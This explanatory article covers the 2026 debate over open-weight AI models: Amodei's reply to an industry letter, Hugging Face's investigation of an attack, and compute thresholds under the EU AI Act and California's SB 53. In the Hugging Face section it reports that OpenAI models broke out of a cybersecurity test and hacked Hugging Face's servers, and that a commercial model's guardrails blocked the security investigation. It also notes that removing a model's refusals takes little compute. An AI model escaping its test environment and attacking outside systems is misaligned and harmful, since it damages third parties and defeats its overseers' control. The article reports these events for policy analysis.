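Anthropic published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 27 July. He denied ever wanting a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", but he was concerned about more capable ones. In the text reprinted in IT-Online's *Anthropic lays out its position on Open Weights* (2026), he argued that guardrails and monitoring are very difficult to apply to open models, and that nobody can withdraw the weights after release. He added that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models wouldn't help, because legitimate businesses are unlikely to be planning attacks.

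Amodei supported three other measures: limiting China's access to powerful chips, stopping large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models* reports that he agreed with the letter about access and competition but doubted two of its claims about safety: that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks attackers have the advantage in biology, since a capable model might help someone prepare a dangerous virus quickly, while defending against it could take years.

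Both sides had money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and cloud companies rent those chips out. Anthropic sells access to closed models that compete with free ones. Google and OpenAI also depend on closed models, so their signatures are harder to explain by self-interest alone, but the letter didn't commit them to releasing their best models.

### Hugging Face's investigation

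Supporters of open models could cite a recent attack in which OpenAI's models broke out of a cybersecurity test and hacked Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face first tried to investigate with a commercial model, but the model's guardrails blocked the work, according to The Indian Express. The company then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model.

The case supports the letter. The attack came from closed models, so keeping weights private had not prevented it, and Hugging Face could run GLM-5.2 during an emergency without needing another company's permission. But a provider could also have solved this access problem by giving verified security teams a less restricted version of a closed model. The case also can't show whether open models help defenders more than attackers overall, because attackers who use them have no reason to report it.

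The balance between the benefits and risks of releasing a model may differ by subject. Security teams can often use the same skills as attackers to find and repair weaknesses, so withholding a model clearly hinders defenders too. In biology, a patch can't protect everyone within days, and the dangerous knowledge may be specific enough to filter out. Biology is Amodei's main example of a danger from open weights, and it is also the subject in which researchers have tested filtering most thoroughly.

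Research access is harder to replace, because studying a model's internals requires its weights. But much of that work doesn't need the most capable models, so research access is a better argument for releasing models in general than for releasing every new one.

### Legal duties in the EU and the US

The EU's AI Act has set duties for developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Under Article 53, they must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties if their weights, architecture and usage information are public.

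Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model doesn't qualify for the exemption if its licence requires some commercial users to obtain separate permission, which probably rules out Kimi K3.1 Pro. The exemption also doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", and any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to be one under the Act. Pretraining takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, so a model with 104 billion active parameters, like Kimi K3.1 Pro, would pass that threshold after about 16 trillion tokens. Under Article 55, developers of models with systemic risk must test them (including against attacks), reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

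People who modify models rarely take on these duties. According to the guidelines, a modifier generally becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. The modifier's duties then cover only the modification.

| Training | Approximate operations |
|---|---|
| Pretraining Llama 3.1 8B on 15 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10²³ |
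| One third of that | 2.4 × 10²³ |
| Training an adapter for it on 100 million tokens | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ |

The adapter uses about one 75,000th of the compute that would make its developer responsible under this rule. Removing a model's refusals can take even less, so a compute threshold doesn't cover one of the modifications that matter most for safety. Other laws still apply to what people do with the altered model.

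Mandatory safety testing before release was still only a proposal at the US federal level when Amodei called for it in July 2026. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers who use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, ten times the EU figure. They must publish a report when they release a new model, and the law's definition of release includes making a model available for others to copy or modify. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. The law probably covers few open-weight models, since a model with 104 billion active parameters would need about 160 trillion pretraining tokens to reach the threshold. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far fewer operations than that threshold.

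Tamirisa and colleagues argue that general negligence law in the United States already requires developers to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and that a developer could be liable if malicious users can easily adapt its model to cause critical harm. This is the view of machine-learning researchers, not a court ruling, but such a duty would give developers a reason to use safeguards that make misuse harder even if they can't prevent it.
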